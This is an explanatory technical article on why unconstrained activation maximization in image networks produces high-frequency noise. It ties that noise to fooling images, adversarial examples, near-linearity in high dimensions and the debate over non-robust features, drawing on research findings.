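# Why unregularized activation maximization produces adversarial noise

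## What happens when an image is optimized to excite a unit, with no other constraint?

Activation maximization is a technique for studying what a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks one number that the network computes, for instance its score for "bell pepper", and searches for an image that makes this number as large as possible. When the aim is to show what a part of the network detects, the technique also goes by the name feature visualization. One might expect the search for a high bell-pepper score to end in a picture of a bell pepper. If nothing but the score guides the search, it usually doesn't. With an ordinary image network the result is mostly fine-grained noise in which people see nothing, and yet the network gives it a very high score. (Networks trained to resist small worst-case changes to their input are an exception.)

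### Pixels, units and gradients

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in total. The image can therefore be treated as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, called pixel space. Moving the point a little along one axis makes one colour of one pixel slightly brighter or darker. An image picked at random from this space looks like television static.

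A convolutional network turns such a point into class scores through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below, and each filter produces a map, or channel, of how well its pattern matches at every position. Simple nonlinear operations come between these layers. A rectifier (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a typical network of the time, with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256, followed by fully connected layers. The final layer outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each class in the ImageNet challenge, which uses a large collection of labelled photographs.

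A unit is any single number in such a network that one can maximize: the value of one filter at one position (a neuron), the mean of a channel, or a class score. A class score can be either a logit, which is the raw output of the last layer, or a probability, which the softmax function computes by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit, because a search can raise the probability by lowering the other 999 logits without adding anything of the class to the image. When they maximized the probability instead, the images were less distinct.

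The input gradient for a given image and unit is a list of 150,528 derivatives, one for each colour value in the image. Each derivative measures how fast the unit's value changes as that colour value rises. Backpropagation computes the list in a single backward pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the unit down to the pixels. At a convolutional layer, the pass convolves the incoming gradient with the flipped filter. At a ReLU, it lets the gradient through only where the input was positive, and at a max-pooling layer, it sends the gradient to the position in each window that held the maximum. The list has the same shape as the image, so one can display it as a picture.

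Training a network adjusts its weights to fit the images. Activation maximization uses the same gradient-based method to adjust an image's pixels while keeping the weights fixed.

### The search, step by step

Write a(x) for the unit's value on image x. The objective is to find

x* = arg max a(x), over all images x.

"Unregularized" means that this is the entire objective. The search doesn't penalize unnatural-looking images, randomly transform the image during optimization, parameterize the image in a special way, or use a learned model of what pictures look like.

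No formula gives the maximum for a deep network, so the search climbs in small steps. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, give the standard update:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x, with the gradient taken at x(t).

Here ε is the step size, which the researcher chooses by trial, and the starting image x(0) is random noise.

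Suppose that at the start the derivative is +0.02 for one red value and −0.02 for the red value of the pixel to its right. With ε = 1, the first step raises the first value by 0.02, lowers the second by 0.02, and changes every other value in the image in proportion to its own derivative. The image looks almost the same, but the unit's value rises by roughly ε times the sum of the squares of all the derivatives (for a small enough step). The altered pixels switch some ReLUs on or off and move some of the pooling maxima, so backpropagation has to run again on the new image to compute the gradient for the second step. This process repeats until the unit's value passes a chosen threshold or the step budget runs out.

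After T steps, the image equals the starting noise plus ε times the sum of the T gradients, so everything in it besides the starting noise comes from the input gradient. Patterns that the gradients share build up over the steps, while random differences between them tend to cancel. Explaining why the image is noisy therefore largely means explaining why the gradients are noisy and why their noise is consistent enough to add up.

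### What comes out

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran this search on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They got an image full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns that still drew a strong response, and compared it to an optical illusion for neural networks.

"High-frequency" refers to spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness or colour alternates across an image. In a row of eight grey pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 goes through one cycle of dark and light, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 goes through two, and 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 goes through four. Four is the maximum, because the brightness already changes at every pixel. In a row of 224 pixels, the maximum is 112 cycles. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and orientations, and in photographs the low frequencies dominate. Fort and Whitaker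 (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, cite the usual rule that power falls with the square of the frequency, so a wave with 100 cycles across the picture has about a ten-thousandth of the power of a wave with one. Unregularized activation maximization produces images in which high frequencies have a much larger share of the power.

Olah and colleagues also found that carefully tuning the learning rate (the step size) does not remove the noise, which makes it hard to blame an optimizer that keeps overshooting. They found that if the search runs long enough, some of what the unit genuinely detects tends to appear as well, though high-frequency patterns still dominate the image. The gradient therefore seems to carry the recognizable feature, but something else in it is stronger.

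They wrote that they "don't fully understand" why the patterns form, but they named strided convolutions and pooling, which shrink a layer's output by moving a window several pixels at a time, as an important part of the cause. They also thought the patterns were closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misjudges them. In a well-known case, a network labels a photograph of a school bus "ostrich" after a slight change.

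The same thing happens with class scores. Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and followed the gradient of the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early ImageNet network AlexNet. CaffeNet classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but a person sees no pepper in it. They point out that when each pixel changes separately, it is easier to raise a score by scattering small local patterns over the image than by arranging one coherent object. This plausibly explains why the images lack overall structure, but it explains less well why the local patterns are so fine, since a patch of shiny green skin is also a local pattern.

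### Why the first results looked better

The first images produced by activation maximization were fairly clean. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced and named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). For units in the third layer, they obtained shapes resembling digits, and for networks trained on patches of natural images, they found corner detectors, among other things. To their surprise, nine random starts led to roughly the same image for most units.

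Erhan and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale, however. Their images were handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and grey patches of 12 × 12 pixels. Their networks had densely connected layers without convolution and had learned from unlabelled data. They also constrained the search by rescaling the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples, which kept it from growing ever more intense. When they moved to patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search stopped converging on a single maximum. They suspected that the method had worked only because the data were simple, but thought convolutional networks would probably bring back good visualizations even for large images. Without regularization, convolutional networks did not do so.

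Simonyan and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They started from an all-zero image rather than noise and penalized the sum of the squared pixel values. Aspects of the classes are visible in the resulting images. Neither of these early studies, then, ran the search without a constraint. Comparing the pictures of 2009 with those of 2017 does not isolate a cause, because image size, convolution, the training method and the constraint on the norm all changed.

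### The noise in newer networks

Practitioners still have to suppress the noise with penalties on large or abruptly changing pixel values, with random shifts and rotations of the image during the search, or with learned image models that keep the search among plausible pictures. *SALVE* (2025), which presents a technique for editing networks through their internal features, combines two such penalties with random transformations to keep out high-frequency artifacts. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) says the naive search typically produces high-frequency artifacts without any consistent global structure. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, give the same warning for ResNet50, a standard convolutional network in which they maximized directions in a layer's activity that stand for concepts such as "car". Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation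 Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also start from the premise that optimizing pixels directly gives noise. They covered three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a design that cuts the image into patches and lets them exchange information.

Most of these remarks are made in passing by people who expect the noise and guard against it, so they are better evidence of shared experience than of anything measured. Fort and Whitaker made a more informative comparison. They used CLIP, a family of models that turn images and captions into comparable lists of 512 numbers, and searched for an image whose list matches that of a given caption. Optimizing the pixels directly produced adversarial-looking patterns, and they note that such a search often finds a near-perfect match that looks like meaningless noise to people. They then wrote the image as a sum of components at resolutions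 from 1 × 1 up to 224 × 224, optimized all of them at once under random shifts and added noise, and got coherent pictures of volcanoes and winter streets. The CLIP models in these experiments were transformers, so the problem is not limited to the convolutional networks of the 2010s. The models also respond well to images that people can recognize, but direct pixel optimization without constraints doesn't find them.

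The remedies don't remove all of the noise. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested several methods on features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The activation-maximization method they tested holds the strength of each frequency to its level in natural images, but it still often produced high-frequency artifacts. Human raters scored how clearly its images for 100 features conveyed a shared concept, and the average was 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 4. Images from a method that steers an image generator averaged 2.92 at a similar level of activation.

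Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, took the method to a model that predicts human brain activity from the internal activity of a video network. One of their targets was the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds preferentially to faces. They built the image from a coarse grid of frequencies and added a mild penalty against fine texture. In colour, the search produced a recognizable face with a high-frequency overlay and a predicted response of 0.343, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. In greyscale it produced a face without the overlay, and the response was 0.339. The texture seems to have bought almost nothing here, which would suggest that a search can pick it up because it is easy to reach, even where a strong response does not require it. (The two runs also differ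 in colour, so this is only a hint.)

Activation maximization also produces noise when the units are inside an image generator. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) studied units of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures by removing noise from a compressed representation of an image. They ran the search in that compressed space instead of pixel space, and compared starting points for six channels of one layer and six features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from the same layer. From a random start, all twelve searches collapsed into high-frequency noise. When the search began from an image that the generator had made with the chosen unit amplified, many of the results showed recognizable things such as feathers, leaves and flowers, but some channels still degenerated into noise at certain stages of generation. Two of the channels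 reached peak values of 14.3 and 11.7, well above their normal ranges of 3 to 5 and 2.5 to 3.5, so the optimization was clearly exciting them.

For units in the early layers, however, a naive version of the search produced clear geometric and coloured patterns without the full set of regularizers. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute this to the gradient passing through few convolutional blocks between an early unit and the image. That fits the suspicion about strides and pooling from 2017. But early units also detect much simpler things than deep ones, which could also explain the clear patterns, and this comparison does not separate the two explanations.

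## Are the resulting images adversarial examples?

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues state that searching without constraints on the image produces adversarial examples. Taken literally, this is slightly wrong, because an adversarial example is a real picture with a small change, and an unconstrained search doesn't start from a real picture or keep the change small. But both searches climb the same gradient, so an explanation of one has a good chance of applying to the other.

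### Two searches, one gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output l:

minimize ‖r‖, such that the network labels x + r as l and every value of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they minimized a weighted sum of ‖r‖ and the network's training loss for the label l, and adjusted the weighting to flip the label with as little change as possible.

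Lowering that loss uses the same input gradients as activation maximization. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the target's probability, and it falls fastest along the input gradient of the target's logit minus an average of all the logits' input gradients, each weighted by its class's current probability. Maximizing a logit follows only the first term, while maximizing a class probability follows the whole difference, so at any given image it changes the pixels in the same direction as lowering Szegedy and colleagues' loss.

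| | Adversarial example | Unregularized activation maximization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | a photograph that the network classifies correctly | random noise |
| What rises | the score of a wrong class | any unit |
| Limit on the change | as small as possible | none |
| Limit on pixel values | 0 to 1 | none in the plain version |
| Stopping point | the label flips | the unit passes a threshold, or the steps run out |
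| Purpose | to make the network err | to find out what the unit detects |

The word "adversarial" fits images from unregularized activation maximization badly in one respect, because a network can misjudge an input only if there is a correct answer. A neuron halfway up the network has no correct value for a picture of static. For a class score, the correct answer is "none of these", but an ordinary ImageNet classifier has no such output. Researchers therefore call a picture a fooling image if people recognize nothing in it but a network assigns it to a class with high confidence. Unregularized activation maximization typically produces fooling images when it maximizes a class score.

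The other obvious difference is the size of the change. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average change of 0.0065 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 (over 64 images), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Larger random changes have much less effect. In a network for handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 200 units, adversarial changes of 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian noise of 0.3 per pixel caused an error rate of only 4.3%. Even noise of 1.0, which makes the digits almost unreadable to people, left 51% of them correctly classified.

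The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that misclassified images lie in rare "pockets", scattered so densely that there is one next to practically every real image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which a random draw from the number line never hits even though there is one arbitrarily close to every point. A deep, strongly nonlinear network may not be needed to create such pockets, since in their own tests a purely linear digit classifier with weak regularization was about as easy to fool, with an average change of 0.062.

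### Fooling images from scratch

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images without starting from a photograph. They used AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, a small convolutional network that misclassifies under 1% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm stores the best image so far for every class, randomly mutates one of them, and replaces the stored image for any class where the mutant scores higher. One version starts from noise and mutates each pixel separately. Within 50 generations, it produced an image of static for each of the ten digits that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence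 over its 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more.

In a second version, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition. AlexNet's median confidence in these images reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, compared with 86.7% for real photographs that it classified correctly. Many of the images contained a distinctive feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", but the researchers judged that nobody would guess the class without the label.

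They also ran gradient ascent on AlexNet's class probabilities, which is almost the simplest form of activation maximization. The search started from the average ImageNet image plus noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step and continued until the probability reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made them more recognizable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%.

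Both pixel-by-pixel searches could in principle have produced any image. Random mutation mostly got stuck on AlexNet, while following the gradient led to near-certain classifications. Nguyen and colleagues averaged each evolved image's score over ten crops, which may account for part of the gap. Static that excites a particular ImageNet class therefore seems to be rare, and finding it requires knowing which way to change each pixel.

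Adding fooling images to the training data made an ImageNet network much harder to fool but did not protect LeNet. Nguyen and colleagues gave each network an extra class for these images, retrained it and evolved new images against the result. On ImageNet, a single retraining cut the median confidence for new images from 88.1% to 11.7%. With LeNet, new images still reached a median confidence of 99.15% on the last of 15 such networks. The team suspects that the results differ because patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. All of this retraining used patterned images, so it is weak evidence about the static that gradient ascent produces.

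Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, came closer to that case. They trained a network to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and to spread its confidence evenly over the classes when given slightly blurred noise. Its average confidence on such noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. But when they used gradient ascent to change each value in the noise images by up to 0.3, confidence rose to 98.5%. Under this test, confidence stayed low, at 11.2%, only when they had trained the network on the highest-confidence noise that gradient ascent could find nearby.

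This last kind of training also lowered the network's average confidence on adversarial examples made from real photographs, none of which it had seen in training, from 100% to 63%. Average confidence fell from 100% to 37% for a network that reads house numbers, but only to 86% for one that sorts photographs into 100 classes. These results are good evidence that fooling images and adversarial examples share at least part of their mechanism.

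### Many small pushes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the pockets with something much simpler. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of n pixel values:

a(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A linear model's input gradient is its list of weights w, whatever the image. If each pixel value can change by at most e, the output rises most when every value with a positive weight goes up by e and every value with a negative weight goes down by e. The output then rises by e times the sum of all the |wᵢ|. This increase grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no value changes by more than e.

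For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 150,528. If the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, their average absolute value is √(2/π)·s, or about 0.80s, so the aligned change raises the output by about 120,100·e·s. If the sign of each change is instead chosen by a coin toss, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical effect (its standard deviation) is √150,528·e·s, or about 388·e·s. The aligned change moves the output about 310 times as far, although both changes alter every value by the same amount.

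With s = 0.01 and e equal to one brightness step, the aligned change adds 4.7 to the output, and the random change typically moves it by 0.015. If the unit is a logit and the other logits don't change, adding 4.7 multiplies the odds of the class by about 110. In general, the ratio of the aligned change to the random one is √(2n/π), which is only 22 for a grey digit of 28 × 28 pixels.

Plain gradient ascent moves each value in proportion to its derivative instead of by a fixed e. For changes of equal Euclidean length, the ratio becomes √n, here 388. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be roughly √n times as long as the smallest label-flipping change to flip the label, if the boundaries between classes are nearly flat. They tested this on two ImageNet networks by searching for the smallest change within a random subspace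 with a hundredth of the dimensions. There the change should be ten times as long as in the full space, and on average it was 10.4 times as long. The linear arithmetic therefore works well for deep networks, at least around real photographs.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this results from how networks are designed. Designers choose ReLUs and similar components because they keep networks nearly linear, which makes them easy to train. In such a network, a single step along the sign of the gradient should cause most of the errors, and it often did. One step with e = 0.25 made a digit network misclassify 89.4% of its test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

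A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 put 93.4% of pure noise images into some class with a probability above one half, about half of them into "frog" and none into "truck". After a single gradient step towards "truck", the network classified every noise image tested as a truck. One step succeeded 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the hardest class, and 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. This is activation maximization with only one step, and it suggests that the search doesn't have to find anything intricate.

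The linear account also offers a reason why these images transfer from one network to another. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images against one copy of AlexNet, a second copy with different random initial weights gave about 64% of them the same label. The figure was around 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. If networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, the same changes to an image should work on all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues found some support for this with digits. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

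### Why the aligned change looks like static

In the worked example, the aligned change is +e or −e at each pixel, matching the sign of that pixel's weight. Because the weights are independent, the sign at one pixel does not depend on the sign at the next, so the pattern is random noise, like television static.

Smooth changes have little effect on such a unit. Brightening a square of 100 × 100 pixels evenly by e alters 30,000 values, but the positive and negative weights inside the square nearly cancel, so the typical effect is 173·e·s. Changing each of those values by e in the direction of its weight's sign has an effect of about 23,900·e·s, which is 138 times as large. Recognizable objects consist largely of smooth surfaces and continuous edges, so following this gradient does little to produce them.

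However, all of this follows from the example's assumption that the weights are independent. If neighbouring weights were alike, the aligned change would be smooth. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) constructed such a case with images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half was always random static, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images had weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. Following its gradient from an image with a black right half turns that half grey and then white, which gives a valid member of the other class. So a linear unit with 10,000 inputs can have a clean gradient. Linearity and high dimension explain why many small changes add up to a large effect, but not why the changes alternate so quickly from pixel to pixel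 in real networks.

Evidence from simple trained classifiers is open to dispute. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the weights of a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, and thought nobody would connect the pattern of positive and negative weights with the two digits. Tanay and Griffin saw the same weights as roughly an average 3 minus an average 7, made up mostly of low frequencies. They contrasted this with the change that fools GoogLeNet, which is mostly high frequencies. The weights do resemble the difference of the averages, so the digit classifier is a poor model for the noise that comes out of deep networks.

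### Confidence far from the data

The linear argument covers only small changes to the image, but activation maximization continues well beyond them. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence almost always rises, rather than leveling off, as an image moves far from the training data.

As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the whole network computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Pixel space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the network is linear (strictly, affine) within each. This also holds for networks with max pooling, convolutions and residual connections. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.

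Multiplying any image x by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't return to one it has left, and there are finitely many, so it eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, every logit is a straight-line function of α. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others keeps growing, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. If two classes have slopes of 3 and 2 and equal constants, the probability of the first is 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. The proof requires the classes to have different weights in the final region, so that slopes tie only on exceptional rays.

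If a logit settles at a positive slope along even one ray, it has no maximum, so the x* that activation maximization is supposed to find does not exist. The researcher gets whatever image the search had reached when it stopped.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images, because their values lie between 0 and 1 and every ray soon leaves that range. They tested this by scaling up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit network and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three networks trained on colour images. Scaling by these factors takes most of the images out of the valid range. When they forced scaled noise back into the range, confidence was still above 95% in at least 98.7% of cases.

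Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently. They respond according to an input's distance from stored points, so their predicted probabilities become even across the classes as the input moves away from all of those points. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a shallow RBF network gave no class a probability above one half on any of their noise images. This fits the linear account, but they could not train deeper RBF networks to be accurate.

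*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out a more common exception. Layer normalization rescales a layer's values separately for each input, which keeps the logits bounded however far the input is from the data. (Batch normalization, which takes its scale from the training data, may not have this effect.) Transformers normally use layer normalization, including the CLIP models from which Fort and Whitaker got adversarial-looking patterns in 2025, so the noise can't depend on logits growing without limit far from the data. The theorem doesn't predict noise anyway, because multiplying an image by α changes its contrast but not its pattern. Scaling up a sharp photograph of a pepper in this way normally leads to near certainty too.

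### Where the linear account falls short

Tanay and Griffin also objected that although the effect of the aligned change grows with the number of pixels, so does w·x, the unit's output for the original image. The ratio between the two stays the same as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. They enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, trained linear classifiers on 3s and 7s at both sizes, and measured how far they had to move the images along the gradient before 99% were misclassified. The distance was about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, although the larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

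This is a serious problem for the claim that high dimension makes adversarial changes invisible, but it matters less for activation maximization. A change that flips a photograph's label has to outweigh the evidence already in the picture, whereas a search that starts from noise has little to outweigh. For that search, the relevant comparison is between the aligned direction and a random one, and the factor of 310 still holds.

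The claim that networks are "too linear" has held up less well. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range. One large step along the sign of the gradient cut its accuracy to 38.0%, while twenty small steps, with the gradient recomputed each time, cut it to 0.2%. On a linear function, the single step would have been the best possible attack, so the gradient must change direction considerably even within this small range. They also found that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, which may be why Fawzi and colleagues detected little curvature in random subspaces.

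They then trained the network further on adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 61.0% under the single-step attack and 56.9% under the twenty-step attack, so the more robust network was also much closer to linear. To test whether reducing curvature itself helped, they trained another network with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Under changes of up to 8 brightness steps, it kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 0.0% for a standard network and 43.7% for an adversarially trained one. Qin, Martens and Gowal (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, also had success on ImageNet by training the loss to behave linearly near the training images. They reached 47% accuracy under changes of up to 4 brightness steps, a record at the time.

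So too much linearity can't be what distinguishes networks that produce static from networks that don't. The formula from the linear argument still applies. A nearly linear unit rises by e times the sum of the sizes of its derivatives, so it resists small changes if that sum is small. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adversarial training of a simple linear classifier amounts to subtracting e times this sum from its score for the correct class during training. They also found that adversarial training made the learned weights of a deeper digit network more localized and easier to interpret.

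The linear account doesn't explain why ordinary training makes the sum so large and distributes it so noisily over the pixels. Tanay and Griffin argue that a classifier can pick up large weights along directions in which the training images hardly vary, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes these weights. Another possibility is that the noisy weights improve accuracy because they respond to faint patterns that help predict the class, even though people don't notice them.

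## Does the noise contain anything the network uses on real images?

If noisy weights do improve accuracy by responding to faint patterns, a photograph might contain thousands of these patterns. Each would barely help predict the class on its own, but together they might predict it better than any visible feature. Gradient ascent would then be accumulating real evidence for the class, even though the result looks like static to people.

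### Ten thousand weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a small artificial task in which this happens. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers. The first number, x₁, equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. Each of the other d numbers is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d.

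With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, so the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03·y but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average then has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction of zero, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that averages only the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses x₁ alone.

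Moving every weak feature by 0.06 against the label shifts the mean of the average from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, and the same classifier is then wrong 99.87% of the time. No feature moves by more than 6% of its standard deviation, and x₁ doesn't move.

Gradient ascent makes the same kind of change. The unit to maximize is

a(x) = (x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀₀₀₁) / 10,000

and its derivative is 0.0001 for every weak feature and 0 for x₁. Each step raises all the weak features by the same tiny amount and leaves x₁ alone. An unregularized search also has no reason to stop at a rise of 0.06. Once every weak feature has risen by 1, the unit's value is about 1, or some 33 times its typical value for a real example of the class. Someone who recognizes the class by x₁ would see no trace of it in the result and would call the change noise.

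(As written, the weak features all rise together, which in an image would look like a slight brightening. Flipping the sign of a random half of them, along with their weights in the classifier, turns the change into static and leaves the mathematics the same. Like the linear argument, the model doesn't explain why the noise in real networks is fine-grained.)

The toy model uses the same arithmetic as the linear argument, but it also gives a reason for the small weights to exist: they make the classifier more accurate.

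The averaging classifier is an extreme case because it ignores x₁. The most accurate classifier for this task also uses x₁, with a weight of ln 19, or about 2.9, compared with 0.06 for each weak feature. Gradient ascent on that classifier changes x₁, but about four fifths of the rise in its output still comes from the weak features. This loosely resembles the results of Olah and colleagues' long searches on GoogLeNet, in which what the unit detects appeared in the image without dominating it.

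Tsipras and colleagues proved that the weakness is unavoidable in this task. Any classifier with 99% accuracy falls to at most 19% when an adversary can change each number by 0.06, whereas a classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% with or without the adversary. They looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits and found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlate only weakly with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels no weight.

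### Learning from adversarial changes alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such clues in real photographs. In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For labels y = ±1, they measure two things:

- usefulness: the average of y·f(x) over the data
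- robust usefulness: the average of the lowest value that y·f(x + δ) can take under any allowed small change δ

A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but robust usefulness below zero, so small changes can reverse its relation to the label. In the toy task with changes of up to 0.06, the average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95 and a robust usefulness of −0.95. The values for x₁ are 0.90 and 0.84.

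In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph to make an adversarial example that a standard network assigned to a chosen target class. They then labelled it with that class, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "frog". They trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

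The training set had two versions. In one, the target class was random for each photograph, so the visible content had no systematic relation to the new label. In the other, a fixed rule assigned the targets, so that, for example, every dog was labeled "frog". In this second version, the visible content predicted the new label perfectly during training, but relying on it gave the wrong answer on the test photographs.

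| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| relabelled, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the more striking result because a network that learned only what people see in those images would have classified every test dog as a frog. The small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

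Another of their experiments is closer to activation maximization. They started with an unrelated photograph and changed its pixels by gradient descent until a standard network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to a chosen training image. The result still tended to look like the starting photograph. But a network trained on such images, each with the label of the chosen training image, classified real photographs well, though it had almost no robustness to small changes. This also worked when the new network had a different architecture. When they used a robust network to guide the pixel changes instead, ordinary training on the resulting images produced a classifier with a fair amount of robustness.

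These results favour the view that optimizing pixels on a standard network adds real class information to an image in a form that people can't recognize. But the experiments start from photographs and make mostly subtle changes, so they don't show how much of the noise from unconstrained optimization is such information.

### The replies

Two of the researchers whom the online journal *Distill* invited to comment were sceptical of the relabelling result at first, but reproduced it with their own code (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*). Researchers found it harder to settle what the result means.

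Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that ordinary, robust features could have slipped into the random-target images. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Under random labels it predicts nothing, but nudging every image slightly towards its new label creates a faint correlation, and a new network can learn to rely on it. To measure this, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that provably resist small changes. On the random-target set it reached 23.5% accuracy on real test images, well above chance, so leakage explains part of that result. On the fixed-rule set it reached 6.81%, which is below chance, so there the robust features were pointing the wrong way, as intended. The fixed-rule result is therefore the better evidence. (The experiment that matched hidden layers also started from unrelated photographs, so leakage may have helped there too.)

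Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images that have no adversarial changes. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, had it label the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unmodified photographs and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a new network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91% of digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

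The distillation account is probably right as a description, but it still requires useful patterns, because a network can pass on only what it has learned. If the adversarial changes had exploited quirks with no bearing on real photographs, the new network would have learned those quirks, which is roughly what happened in another of the replies.

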